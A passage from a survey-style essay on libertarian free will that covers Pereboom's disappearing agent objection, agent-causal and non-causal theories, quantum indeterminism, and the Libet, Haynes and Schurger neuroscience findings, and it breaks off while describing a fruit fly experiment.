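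Levy objects that Jane controls how she weights her reasons only if that weighting has a sufficient cause. McCall and Lowe answer that this begs the question, since a weighting with a sufficient cause would be determined. That is a fair reply to Levy, but Haji's objection does not require a sufficient cause. As in the replays, another Jane with exactly the same past could give more weight to Colorado instead, and Haji asks what would explain the difference.

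Lemos answers that deliberation takes time. Two Janes who start out exactly alike will soon have different thoughts and experiences, and each will make a choice that makes sense given how she deliberated. Haji replies that we can ask about each act of weighting in turn, beginning with the first, when the two Janes have not yet had any different thoughts. *Free Agency and Lemos's Indeterministic Weightings Model of Libertarian Free Will* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the model. On an episodic reading, Jane weights her reasons in separate acts as she deliberates, and Haji can raise his question about each act. On a non-episodic reading, the reasons get their weights only at the end. That leaves one act to ask about, but it becomes hard to distinguish from the choice it was supposed to explain.

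Lemos must also say what makes the weightings free. Like Kane, he answers that they need only meet compatibilist standards. Jane must not be acting under coercion or a hidden neuroscientist's control. She must respond to reasons, and her weightings must fit her desires about which of her desires to act on. Mele had objected to Kane that if compatibilist control is enough for efforts, we no longer have a reason to think any choice requires more. The same objection applies to Jane's weightings.

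Lemos replies that compatibilist control ensures only that an act comes from the person's character. In a deterministic world, her genes and surroundings would have produced that character, and she could not have helped shape it in a way that made her ultimately responsible for it. Undetermined choices let her shape it in that way, and they reflect who she is only because she has ordinary control over the weightings that lead to them. He thinks that without this kind of control we could not make sense of desert, proper pride or proper gratitude.

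Haji argues that Lemos cannot treat weightings and decisions so differently. Suppose John gives far too much weight to his reasons for stealing and believes it is wrong to do so. He may well be to blame for the weighting, as he would be for a decision. If compatibilist control is enough to make him responsible for the weighting, Lemos has to explain why it would not be enough for the decision. If it is not enough, Lemos has not yet explained how the weighting can be free.

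Lemos could say that John is responsible for the weighting only to the ordinary degree that compatibilists recognise, and that ultimate responsibility begins with the undetermined choices that follow from it. This gives a clear answer to the problem of enhanced control, since ordinary control makes an act the person's own and indeterminism lets her help make her own character. But it does not explain how she controls which character she makes.

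## Does it help if the agent, and not any event, causes the choice?

On an event-causal account, the agent's reasons and efforts leave two choices open, and it has proved hard to explain how she controls which one she makes. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, argues that this cannot be explained. Suppose that Alice's moral reasons favour telling the truth, her self-interested reasons favour lying, and the two are equally strong. If only events can cause her choice, the relevant events are her having these reasons. They make the two choices equally probable, so they do not settle which one occurs. Nothing else has any causal influence, so nothing, including Alice, settles it. Pereboom calls this the *disappearing agent objection*, because the agent seems to disappear just when we expect her to decide.

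Even if Alice's honesty made her nine times as likely to tell the truth as to lie, her reasons would still not settle whether she told it. Pereboom concludes that she lacks the control needed for moral responsibility, by which he means the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame simply for what they did, and not because blaming them does some good.

David Velleman complained in 1992 that on the usual theory of action, beliefs and desires cause movements while the person is merely the place where this happens. He proposed that a desire to act on the best reasons could play the agent's role. Pereboom answers that this desire cannot settle the choice when someone's reasons are balanced, since it favours neither option.

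### What the objection adds to the luck argument

The luck argument compares two possible worlds with the same past and concludes that the difference between the choices is luck. Pereboom thinks this comparison doesn't identify the real problem. Suppose that Alice herself, and not any event, caused her truthful answer, and that nothing determined her to cause it. In another world with the same past, she causes a lie. The worlds again have the same past but different choices, yet Pereboom doesn't think the difference is luck, because the worlds differ only in what Alice causes. On his view, it isn't a problem that the past left the outcome open, as long as someone settles it.

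He has come to a similar view of the problem of enhanced control. He used to argue that indeterminism adds no control because it only stops prior causes from determining what the agent does. Franklin persuaded him that this might be enough to add control if the agent already had a power of her own to cause her choices. He now thinks that power is missing from event-causal accounts.

### Replies from the event-causal side

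In *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, Clarke replies that nothing before the decision settled whether Alice would make it, and that she settles it simply by making it. Balaguer likewise says that in a torn decision, the conscious decision itself settles which option the person chooses. Pereboom grants that this is good English, but denies that it describes an exercise of control. On an event-causal account, exercising control means causing something, and a decision does not cause itself.

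Mele and Ekstrom point out that people make decisions, and that events in people do not. Mele's example is Sam, who sinks free throws, which his beliefs and skills cannot do. Pereboom replies that an event-causal theorist may talk this way but must still hold that what makes it true that Sam sank the shot is that events involving Sam caused the ball to go in. If we ask which events made it true that Alice told the truth rather than lied, we find only reasons that could have led to either choice.

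Clarke has a stronger answer, which is to reject a principle that Pereboom's argument needs. The principle is that if Alice's causing something consists in certain events' causing it, then she settles the matter only if those events settle it. Suppose that to decide is to cause oneself to have an intention, and that this consists in one's reasons' causing the intention. Alice's reasons might have been present without causing the intention, so they don't settle whether she decides, but she settles it by deciding. If Pereboom insists that settling a matter requires a kind of causing that doesn't consist in events' causing anything, he assumes what he set out to prove unless he gives an argument for this.

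Pereboom's own account of settling makes his position harder to defend. He says an agent settles whether an act occurs if her reasons cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. Read literally, this means Alice settles whether she tells the truth when her reasons for honesty cause her to tell it, even though they might not have. Pereboom must therefore require something more for settling. *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (Mele 2024) also criticizes the notion of settling, on which Pereboom's argument mainly depends.

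But Clarke's ordinary sense of "settle" gives libertarians very little. In this sense, Clara settles whether she turns the key if she still makes a decision about it after the scientists' device scrambles her brain. Clarke claims to have shown only that Pereboom's objection does not refute event-causal accounts, not that such an account can give us free will.

### The person as a cause

The obvious remedy is to say that Alice herself causes her choice. Everyone agrees that people cause things in some sense, as the sun causes sunburn. On the usual analysis, a thing causes an event just in case some other event involving that thing causes it. A wrecking ball, for example, knocks down a wall because its swinging into the wall makes the wall fall. On an *agent-causal account*, this analysis fails for free choices, because the person causes the choice and her causing it does not consist in any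 event's causing it.

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that a cause in the strict sense is a being with the power both to produce an effect and not to produce it. Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in the 1960s, borrowing Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff that moves a stone. In Chisholm's view, the man makes something happen in his own brain, and no earlier event makes him do so. In this respect people resemble a prime mover, which moves other things although nothing moves it. On this view, a person, unlike the events in her life, cannot be an effect, so she is literally an uncaused cause.

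Timothy O'Connor has developed the most detailed recent version of this view. He holds that a decision is a complex event in which an agent causes herself to have an intention, and that the agent does not cause this complex event. *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism* explains why he thinks it follows that earlier events cannot determine anyone to decide. To trigger a complex event, one must bring about its first part. For example, to trigger a button's causing a bell to ring, one must press the button. When a person causes an intention, the first part is the person, and earlier events do not bring a person about each time she decides.

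Other philosophers think earlier events could determine how someone uses this power. *No Easy Compatibilism* lists Ned Markosian among those who defend compatibilism, and he defends it by appealing to agents as causes. Pereboom also finds determined agent causation coherent. If they are right, a libertarian cannot derive indeterminism from agent causation and must require it separately.

On O'Connor's view, Alice's decision is her causing an intention. If she does not cause her causings, then she does not cause her decision, and Pereboom thinks her control over it would not be causal at all. He prefers to adapt Chisholm's suggestion that when I cause my arm to rise, I also bring about the event of my causing it to rise. Pereboom identifies this event with my decision to raise my arm. This avoids a regress because I bring about both events in performing one act.

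### Acting for a reason

An agent who causes her choice must also make it for a reason, or it will be no better than a spasm. On O'Connor's account, only the agent causes her intention, so he cannot say that her reasons cause the choice. He says instead that a reason explains her decision by being part of what she intends. A wish explains the decision if she had the wish beforehand, believed that the act would help to satisfy it, and caused herself to have an intention to act now *in order to satisfy that wish*.

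Requiring the intention to refer to the agent's reasons seems too demanding for ordinary decisions, because people often decide for many reasons at once and it is implausible that the intention refers to all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also compares O'Connor's explanation with that of a brush fire that lightning starts after a drought. The dryness explains why the lightning caused the fire only because it helped to bring this about, and the explanation does not depend on any feature of the fire. But in O'Connor's account, a wish can explain why Alice caused an intention without contributing causally at all, as long as the intention refers to it.

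Clarke developed, but did not endorse, an alternative on which both the agent and her reasons cause the choice. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth. He sees reasons for each and intends to make up his mind now. There is some chance that seeing the reasons for honesty will cause him to decide to tell the truth, and some chance that seeing the reasons for lying will cause him to decide to lie. Clarke adds that, by a law of nature, Leo will make either decision in these circumstances, and his reasons will cause it, only if he causes it too. So if Leo decides to tell the truth, his reasons for honesty caused the decision without determining it, and he also caused it.

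On this *combined account*, Leo acts for a reason in the same way as on an event-causal account, and he is still a source of his choice. Philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of causation can combine like this. It is also hard to see what difference Leo makes, because he and the reasons on which he acts always work together, and his choices would have the same frequencies even if only the reasons caused them. *An Agent-Causal View of Free Will* presents an earlier version, in which the agent causes the ordering of the reasons for which he acts. Leo would then have a more definite task, putting honesty ahead of his own interests.

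Helen Steward also allows that events help to cause free actions, and holds that people and events are equally basic kinds of cause. On a view like hers, the two depend on each other, so that a person causes something when, and only when, some change in her also causes it. Leo and his recognition of a reason can then both cause his choice without competing. Steward also thinks people can settle matters without forming a full conscious intention, provided the movement remains subordinate to their conscious systems. Absent-minded finger-drumming may be an example. *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* (2015) objects that this view has implausible consequences. Steward's broad notion of settling seems right for finger-drumming, but it doesn't by itself explain how Leo settles a matter on which he has opposing reasons.

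### The replays again

Van Inwagen thinks that agent causation makes no difference to his replay argument. He imagines that Marie would cause the crucial event in her brain in 30 per cent of the replays and not in the rest. Peped quotes his conclusion that episodes of agent causation "do nothing to undermine the prima facie impossibility" of an undetermined free act.

Speaks (2009) sets out the reasoning for Alice in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. Let LIE be a brain event that would determine that she lies, and TRUTH one that would determine that she tells the truth. On the agent-causal account, Alice causes one or the other. If God replayed the moment thousands of times, she would sometimes cause LIE and sometimes TRUTH. The same argument as before would then lead to the conclusion that it was random which of them occurred the first time.

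An agent-causalist can agree that the choice is random if "random" means that nothing beforehand settled which event would occur. But she denies that it is random in the sense that nobody controlled which event occurred, because on her account Alice did. Meghan Griffith takes this line in *Why agent-caused actions are not lucky* (2010), arguing that luck is a problem for event-causal accounts but that nobody has shown it to be one for agent-causal accounts. Luck is something that happens to us, and she holds that "what happens to someone is not something she does" (quoted in Moore, *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*), so causing a choice is not luck. Lemos replied in *Kane’s Libertarian Theory and Luck* that, on a suitable reading, Kane's account escapes her criticism too.

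Mele's luck argument is harder to answer in this way, because it does not use the word "random". Leo causes a decision to tell the truth, but in another possible world with the same past he causes a decision to lie, so which decision he causes looks like a matter of luck. In *Luck and Free Will*, Mele (2014) examines the replies that appeal to agent causation and treats the problem as one about people's control over their decisions.

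Clarke and his co-authors answer Mele in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Leo exercises free will in causing a decision, the difference between the worlds is not just luck, because it lies in how he exercises it. They support this premise by noting that we want free will to leave several alternatives open to us, to let us determine for ourselves which one we pursue, and to make us the origin of what we do. Causation by the agent together with indeterminism seems to provide exactly this.

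Elsewhere Clarke is more cautious. He says that even if Leo settles the matter in both worlds, we can still ask whether it is luck that he settles it differently in each. The question is especially pressing if Leo has carefully judged that he ought to tell the truth but in one world decides to lie anyway. Clarke therefore treats settling and luck as separate problems. He allows that Pereboom may have an answer to the problem of luck, but thinks it needs an argument beyond the claim that the agent is a cause.

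An agent-causalist can give the right sort of reply to Shabo. Shabo asked what is present when Clara decides for herself and missing when the device has scrambled her brain. The agent-causalist can say that Clara causes her choice in the first case and not in the second. But the odds of turning the key are the same in both cases, and so is Clara's state just before she decides. All we know about the power she uses only in the first case is that it makes the choice up to her, which is what Shabo wanted explained.

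Some philosophers think we know the power from experience. Terry Horgan observes that when you raise your arm and clench your fist, you do not feel a wish causing your arm to rise, but feel that you are raising it yourself. This description is fair and explains why agent causation appeals to people, but it doesn't distinguish Clara's two cases, because she would feel the same in both.

### A person and an electron

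C. D. Broad doubted that a thing, as opposed to an event, could be a cause. If Leo existed all morning and the cause of his decision is just Leo, it is hard to see why he decided at noon and not at eleven. Carl Ginet developed this objection. McKay thinks it fails because it demands a contrastive explanation of a free action, but he has a related objection that he thinks succeeds. The combined account can explain the timing, since Leo's intention to make up his mind now is among the causes.

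Agent causation used to look like a special exception for human beings in a world where all other causes were events. Richard Taylor, who believed in it, admitted that it was strange. More philosophers have recently argued that things in general, not only people, are causes. E. J. Lowe and O'Connor, among others, hold that all causation is fundamentally causation by things, while Steward and others hold that things and events are equally basic causes. They often argue for these views from the nature of causation in general, not from free will. If they are right, it is not odd for a person to be a cause.

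If all things, and not only agents, are causes in this basic way, then agent causation isn't special, which is a problem for libertarians. A radium atom would be the undetermined cause of its own decay, and so it too would settle which of several possible futures becomes actual. Clarke remarks that a "disappearing solvent objection" should then work as well as a disappearing agent objection, since an account that mentions only events would leave the water out of how sugar dissolves, just as it leaves Alice out of her choice. If instead only agents cause things in this way, we need a strong reason to believe in such an exception.

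An agent-causalist who accepts that all things are causes has to distinguish Alice from the atom by what she can do. She can see a reason to tell the truth and act on it. This is close to Anscombe's thought that freedom involves acting according to an idea, and it is surely the right place to look. But event-causal libertarians and compatibilists also think that Alice acts on reasons. If acting on reasons is what distinguishes people from electrons, it is less clear what we gain by also insisting that the person is a basic cause.

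### Matching the odds

Even if agent causation makes sense and we have this power, Pereboom argues that it conflicts with physics, because our choices have physical effects, beginning in our brains. If the laws of nature are deterministic, choices that nothing determined would produce brain events that differ from what the laws predict, unless the two always matched by an incredible coincidence.

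Indeterministic laws do not remove the difficulty. Consider all the possible actions whose physical part has a chance of about 0.32 of occurring. Over a large number of cases, we should expect about 32 per cent of them to occur. If people settle which ones occur, and physics does not, it would again be what Pereboom calls a wild coincidence for their choices to match that figure. A mismatch would not strictly contradict the laws, since any run of outcomes is possible, but we have no reason to expect a mismatch. Pereboom thinks we would need agent causation to be free, but he also thinks it conflicts in this way with our best physical theories, so he is a sceptic about free will.

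In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, the philosopher Philip Goff illustrates the argument with his decision whether to water Susan, his Madagascan dragon tree. Suppose physics gives a 90 per cent chance that his particles will end up where they would be if he watered her. If someone made a million exact duplicates of him, about 900,000 of them would water the plant, and repeating the experiment would give about the same number each time. Goff thinks that if the choice were really up to each duplicate, the number should change from one experiment to the next. In his view, fixed probabilities constrain us as much as deterministic laws do, because a deterministic law is just one that gives a probability of 1.

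The word "about" leaves very little room for freedom, though one of his readers answered that it leaves enough. With a million independent duplicates, the standard deviation is 300, so in 95 per cent of the experiments between about 899,400 and 900,600 of them would water the plant.

Goff is less convincing about what freedom would look like. A number that jumped around from one experiment to the next would not show that the duplicates were in control, for the reason Pruss gave about Alice's replays. And if the probability is 0.9 rather than 1, each duplicate can still leave the plant dry without any change in the past or the laws, which is the ability that the Consequence Argument threatened. Pereboom's version does not depend on how free choices would vary, because he asks only why they should agree with a number that physics supplies independently of them.

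Clarke replies that no good argument shows that agent causation must escape the laws of nature. We can apply his point to Leo. The laws might set the chance that Leo will cause a decision to tell the truth. The frequency of his honest decisions would then be no more of a coincidence than the rate at which radium decays, because those chances would govern his own use of his power to cause decisions. Baker (2017), in *Rejecting Pereboom's empirical objection to agent-causation*, likewise argues that the "Wild Coincidence" objection does not undermine the most plausible kind of agent-causal account, which reconciles agent causation with the laws.

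This removes the coincidence, but if the laws and the circumstances set the odds of what Leo will cause, he is more like the radium atom than agent-causalists had hoped. He can still tell the truth or lie, but he cannot make himself do either more often than the odds would lead us to expect. A libertarian can accept this if the odds reflect the agent's reasons and character, as they do when Alice's honesty gives her a nine in ten chance of telling the truth. This is a sensible view of free choice, but it requires giving up the idea that an agent can choose independently of every influence on her.

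Goff's own solution is to treat the agent as a cause that the physical probabilities don't cover. Following the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, he suggests that physical laws describe what will happen when no other causes are at work. If a person is such a cause, she can water the plant more often than physics alone would predict without breaking its laws. This view is coherent, but it commits Goff to departures from the predicted frequencies if people have such powers and use them often enough. He accepts that whether such causes exist is a question for neurobiology.

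Moore describes a related worry about control over physical events. Nobody controlled whether a distant atom decayed billions of years ago, and nobody controls where an electron is in its orbital today. Some undetermined brain events, such as the opening of a calcium channel in a nerve cell, are of the same physical kind. Since nature is uniform, it seems nobody controls them either. If they cause our actions, we do not control our actions.

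The last step, from outer space to the brain, needs more argument. People cannot say which muscle fibres contract when they raise their arms, and could not adjust the fibres one by one, yet they make them contract by raising their arms. Alice might likewise make a channel open by deciding to tell the truth. But if she does, either the chances of its opening already include her influence or her decisions are an extra influence on it, so we again have to choose between Clarke's reply and Goff's.

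### Choices without causes

The remaining libertarians doubt that control consists in causing anything. On a *non-causal account*, a free choice needs no cause, whether an event or a person. Henri Bergson held an early version, arguing that our causal concepts come from physical theory and do not fit time as we consciously experience it. Ginet, Hugh McCann and David Palmer have defended recent versions, and Widerker and Schnall's reply to Mele is also non-causal. On some of these accounts, a free action cannot have causes at all. Others allow undetermined causes but give them no part in making the action free.

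The main reason for denying that free choices have causes is the problem of luck. Ginet argues that if earlier events cause Alice's choice without determining it, then whether it occurs depends on chance, and so is not up to her. He also denies that agents cause their actions. A non-causal account removes the gap between the causes and the choice, where chance seemed to enter. Alice does not have to wait for her reasons to produce a choice, because choosing is simply something she does.

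A non-causal account must say what makes a choice the agent's own doing. Ginet answers that simple actions have an "actish" quality. When Alice makes a decision, it seems to her as if she is directly making it happen. He stresses "as if" because he thinks she is not really causing anything. One problem is that, as Ginet allows, someone could produce an event with the same quality by stimulating Alice's brain, even when she had no relevant desire or intention. Such an event hardly seems to be an exercise of her control.

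McCann appeals to the nature of basic action rather than to a feeling. He says that a basic action is a spontaneous, creative undertaking and is intentional by its very nature. But if a scientist could also produce an intentional event in someone's brain, being intentional would not be enough for control, and McCann's account would depend entirely on spontaneity. He thinks that spontaneity cannot be explained in other terms, and Palmer also takes active control to be basic. They may be right, since explanations have to stop somewhere. But Pereboom objects that Ginet and others describe the agent as making her action happen and making a difference to when it happens, which both sound like causing. Non-causal accounts that rely on such descriptions seem to be agent-causal accounts under another name, and those that give them up still have to say what control is.

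Carr (2022), in *Causality, determination and necessitation in free human action*, draws a related view from Anscombe. According to Carr, Anscombe's account of intentional action implies that being caused or determined by the agent is not what distinguishes free human action. A person acting intentionally knows what she is doing and why. A cat stalking a bird has a simpler form of this knowledge, since it may know that it is stalking the bird without thinking of the bird as its goal. Carr adds that the agent necessitates her action in a sense that does not involve causing it, but accepts that this makes our control more limited than talk of self-determination suggests. This may disappoint libertarians who want more control.

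A second problem concerns reasons, and Ginet illustrates it with an example. A woman has left her glasses in a friend's room, where he is now asleep. She wants the glasses, and she would also like to wake him because she wants his company. But she knows he needs sleep, so she also wants not to wake him. She goes in, believing that this will help her get the glasses and may also wake him. What makes it true that she went in to get the glasses and not to wake him?

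A causal theorist will say that her desire for the glasses caused her to go in, and her desire for company did not. Ginet says that she went in for the glasses if she wanted them beforehand and, as she went in, remembered this desire and intended her going in to satisfy it. If she had no such intention about her desire for company, she did not go in to wake her friend.

But suppose her wish for company got her moving, and her wish for the glasses had no influence on her. She still intends her entry to satisfy the wish for the glasses. Causal theorists will say she is deceiving herself about why she went in. McCann, though no causal theorist, agrees that such an intention is not enough, because someone can have an intention and fail to carry it out. Ginet's condition also seems too complicated for such a simple act, since the woman may intend only to get her glasses and have no intention about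 her own desires. And she presumably formed her intention for a reason, so if we explain that reason in the same way, we start a regress.

McCann makes the reason part of the decision itself. Getting her glasses counts as the woman's reason because she decides to enter *for the sake of getting them*. This account avoids intentions about desires but, like O'Connor's, has difficulty with decisions that people make for many reasons. It also does not help with the case in which her wish for the glasses did not influence her.

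The objection about influence is strong, because we often learn from other people that our real reasons were not the ones we had in mind. Such discoveries make sense if our reasons are among the causes of what we do. A non-causal theorist can reply that these discoveries concern what led up to the decision, and that the woman's purpose in entering was still to get her glasses. This may be true if she formed the purpose sincerely, but it does not show that the purpose explains why she went in.

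Accounts that require free actions to be uncaused face a further difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tony goes to the shop for chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she had not asked, he would have stayed at home, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. Her request made him more likely to go and helps explain why he went, which is good evidence that it was one of the causes. If free actions had to be uncaused, very few of the things people do for one another would be free. Incompatibilism does not require free actions to be uncaused, because a request can be one cause of Tony's going and still leave him able to stay at home.

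## Do brains contain the indeterminism that libertarians need?

All of these accounts require some of our choices to be undetermined. Whether any are depends on physics and on how brains work, so we can't find out just by thinking about agents and causes. The indeterminism would have to be real, not just apparent because we don't know the causes. It would have to affect the process of choosing, since an atom decaying in Alice's toe gives her no alternatives. It would also have to occur at the right time, which most libertarians take to be the moment of choice, though two-stage accounts place it earlier. And it would have to leave Alice in control of what she does.

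Balaguer argues that a wholly undetermined torn decision would be free, but he thinks we have no good reason to believe or deny that anyone has ever made one.

According to the philosopher Marcelo Fischborn, neuroscientists might be able to refute libertarianism without showing that the whole universe is deterministic. They might discover a local law, such as that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in someone's brain, she decides to press the left button. Once the pattern had occurred, she could not choose otherwise. But neuroscientists could not confirm libertarianism without help from physics. As Fischborn reports, Adina Roskies points out that neurons can look indeterministic even if the physics beneath them is deterministic, because tiny unmeasured differences can have large effects.

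### What quantum mechanics leaves open

Physicists describe an electron by a wave function, which changes according to Schrödinger's equation. The equation is deterministic, since the wave function at one moment fixes the wave function at later moments. Suppose an electron's wave function combines two states, "up" and "down", with weights *a* and *b*. Measuring the electron gives "up" with probability |*a*|² or "down" with probability |*b*|², and never a mixture. But if we apply Schrödinger's equation to the electron and the measuring device together, we get a combination of "up, and the device reads up" and "down, and the device reads down". Nobody has seen a device in such a state, and physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement.

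On collapse interpretations, a combination of two possible states collapses into one of them, and nothing determines which. On the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have exact positions, the wave function guides them, and their starting positions determine the result. On Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, in branches of the universe that no longer affect each other, and the universe as a whole develops deterministically. All three fit the experiments physicists have done so far.

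Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, nevertheless argue that the evidence is strongly against determinism. One of their arguments starts from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which the more sharply defined a particle's position is, the less sharply defined its momentum. They take this to be a fact about the world and not only about measurement, citing as evidence zero-point energy, the energy that remains in a system even at absolute zero. They conclude that a complete statement of the facts at an instant, which determinism presupposes, is impossible.

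This does not follow. The wave function may be a complete description of the facts, and it is definite even though it does not give the particle both a sharp position and a sharp momentum. Many-worlds theorists hold this view. Zero-point energy does not help decide the matter, because deterministic interpretations predict it too.

Bell's theorem shows that hidden variables, meaning unobserved properties that would determine the results of measurements, cannot reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics if influences between distant particles never travel faster than light. Potter and colleagues also say that the theorem seems to rule out hidden variables, but it does not rule out pilot-wave theory, a hidden-variable theory in which distant particles affect each other instantly. Some physicists find such influences unacceptable, but that does not refute the theory.

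Potter and colleagues object that the many-worlds interpretation does not help explain why only one possibility occurs in the universe we experience. Its defenders answer that every possibility occurs, and that each observer sees only her own branch. They have more trouble explaining what it means to call one result more probable than another. The evidence seems to better support Balaguer's view that it is an open question whether any quantum events are undetermined.

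The choice between interpretations of quantum mechanics matters to libertarians in more than one way. If Everett was right and Alice's choice depends on a quantum event, she tells the truth in one branch and lies in another. She then has two futures but does not select either.

### From atoms to brains

Many philosophers think that even if collapse really happens and is undetermined, this makes no difference to brains. Potter and colleagues call the arguments for this view "Las Vegas arguments", because they are meant to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there.

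One of these arguments relies on decoherence, the process by which a quantum system's contact with its surroundings stops its possible states from interfering with each other. Decoherence explains why we never see a cat that is both alive and dead, but not why we find it alive rather than dead. So if collapse selects the result at random, decoherence does not remove the randomness.

Another argument is that large numbers of random events average out, as they do in a planet's orbit. Potter and colleagues reply that some large systems are chaotic, which means that small differences in them grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers with fewer decimal places. The new run followed the old one closely at first, then lost all resemblance to it. A difference that doubles a hundred times becomes about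 10³⁰ times larger. Brains seem to be chaotic, so undetermined differences between molecules could grow into differences in what people do.

Potter and colleagues go further and claim that even classical physics, the physics of Newton and Maxwell, is not deterministic. They argue that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, whereas an exact real number has infinitely many digits. On their view, physical quantities therefore have no exact values, and in a chaotic system the missing digits eventually affect what happens. They mention simulations of three black holes whose later paths depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which they take to be the smallest possible division of space. They similarly argue that the early universe could not have contained enough information to settle everything that came later.

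But a limit on information does not rule out determinism. A computer has a finite memory, yet each of its states leads to exactly one next state. A short program determines every digit of pi without storing them. If the distant digits of a quantity do not exist, something must still happen when they would have mattered, and that outcome may or may not be due to chance. Chaos can amplify existing indeterminism but cannot create it.

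Potter and colleagues are more persuasive about how indeterminism would work in the brain. They propose that everything in the brain is slightly indefinite all the time. A large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second, and on their view earlier conditions do not exactly fix the outcome of any of them. Philosophers often imagine instead a brain that runs deterministically until a single quantum event intervenes, like van Inwagen's pulse at the fork. Potter and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that single quantum events can generally sway a neuron, or that the firing of one neuron sways a mammal's decisions.

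If they are right, libertarians need not look for a single gap in the causal chain, but they do need to know how likely the alternatives are. A one-in-ten-million chance of lying would not help Alice much, and Potter and colleagues do not estimate such chances for any human choice.

Moore summarises evidence that libertarians often cite about the junctions between neurons. When a signal reaches the end of a neuron, the neuron does not always release the chemical that passes the signal on, and sometimes it releases the chemical when no signal has arrived. Neuroscientists call this process stochastic, meaning that they can describe it only with probabilities. They have found the same process in squid and in neurons in a dish.

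*Problem of Free Will in Determinism and Indeterminism* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a person's action certainly depends on a single quantum event. An excited atom emits a photon in a random direction, and an observer in the dark has agreed to press a button if she sees a flash. If her pupil is 7 millimetres wide and 10 centimetres from the atom, about one photon in 3,300 will enter it. People can detect single photons at rates above chance.

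This shows that quantum events can have large effects, which refutes the claim that they never matter at our scale. But the observer resembles the person at Dennett's answer box, because she decided what to do before the photon arrived, and the photon only determined which part of her plan she carried out.

### Libet's clock

The best-known experiments on choice seem to favour determinism. In the 1960s, according to Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Free Will*, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that negative electrical activity, recorded with electrodes on the scalp, builds up slowly before voluntary movements. This build-up is called the readiness potential. In the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a dot move round a clock face and flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, the participants reported where the dot had been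 when they first became aware of wanting to move.

On average, the readiness potential began about 500 milliseconds before the movement and about 350 milliseconds before the reported awareness. Libet concluded that the brain initiates voluntary acts unconsciously, though he thought people could still veto them.

The timing alone does not show that the readiness potential determines the movement. The signal is too faint to see in a single trial, so Libet averaged recordings from the 1.4 seconds before each movement and stored data only when people moved. As Fischborn points out, this method could not have detected readiness potentials that were not followed by movement, even if they were common. The readiness potential might make a movement possible, or more likely, without settling whether it will happen.

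In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and their colleagues looked for brain activity that predicted *what* people would choose. Participants pressed a left or a right button and reported when they had decided, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Patterns of activity seven to ten seconds before the reported decision predicted which button they would press. The researchers concluded that unconscious activity had determined the decisions.

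But the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. In information theory's terms, such a prediction removes about 3 per cent of the uncertainty about an even choice. A slight bias towards the left button would explain this accuracy. Haynes's later study predicted whether people would choose to add or subtract about as accurately, four seconds before they were aware of choosing. Scientific American adds that brain activity four seconds before an act cannot in general determine the act, because we can respond to changes in our situation much faster than that.

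The errors in these predictions do not support libertarians either. Runyan reports in *Including or Excluding Free Will* that such predictions are wrong about 41 per cent of the time until milliseconds before people act, and about 17 per cent of the time even then. A scanner records the combined activity of great numbers of neurons, and better instruments might reveal causes that it misses. The errors show how much the predictive models leave out, but not that anything is undetermined.

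### Noise that adds up

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. They described the activity that leads to a movement as a quantity *x* that changes in small steps:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

Here Δ*t* is the length of a step, and *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that drains activity faster as *x* grows. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Without the noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*, below the threshold, and the person would never move. The noise makes *x* wander up and down until a run of upward fluctuations happens to carry it over the threshold.

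Libet lined up his recordings at the moment of movement and averaged backwards. If we do the same with many of these wandering paths, the average rises gradually towards the threshold, because we have selected occasions when *x* was about to reach it. So the slow rise need not mark a decision the brain has already made. To test the model, Schurger and his colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they liked, but to press it at once if they heard a click. The model implies that people will respond fastest when *x* is already high. The recordings did show a slow build-up before the clicks that people answered fastest.

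On this model, nothing settles the movement half a second in advance, so Libet's results are no longer evidence for an unconscious decision. But the model requires only fluctuations unrelated to the task, which thousands of deterministic neurons involved in other activity could produce. Computer simulations of the model normally generate the noise with a deterministic random number generator.

Even if the fluctuations are undetermined, they would settle *when* someone flexes a finger, and she has no reason to prefer one moment to another. Ullmann-Margalit called this picking. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz et al., 2019) compared such cases with choices that people cared about. Participants chose between two charities. In some trials the charity they chose could receive $1,000, and in others both would receive the same amount whatever they chose. The usual readiness potential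 appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the choices that mattered. So we may not learn much from Libet's experiments or Schurger's model about what happens in Alice's brain when she decides whether to lie.

### Flies in a white room

An experiment on fruit flies might seem closer to what libertarians want, because the flies' behaviour varied even when their surroundings did not change. For *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues tethered flies inside a cylinder and measured the force with which they tried to turn left or right. One group saw only a plain white wall, a second could steer in relation to a single black stripe, and a third was surrounded by an even pattern. The flies in the white cylinder still made sudden turns, and the researchers analysed the intervals between these turns.

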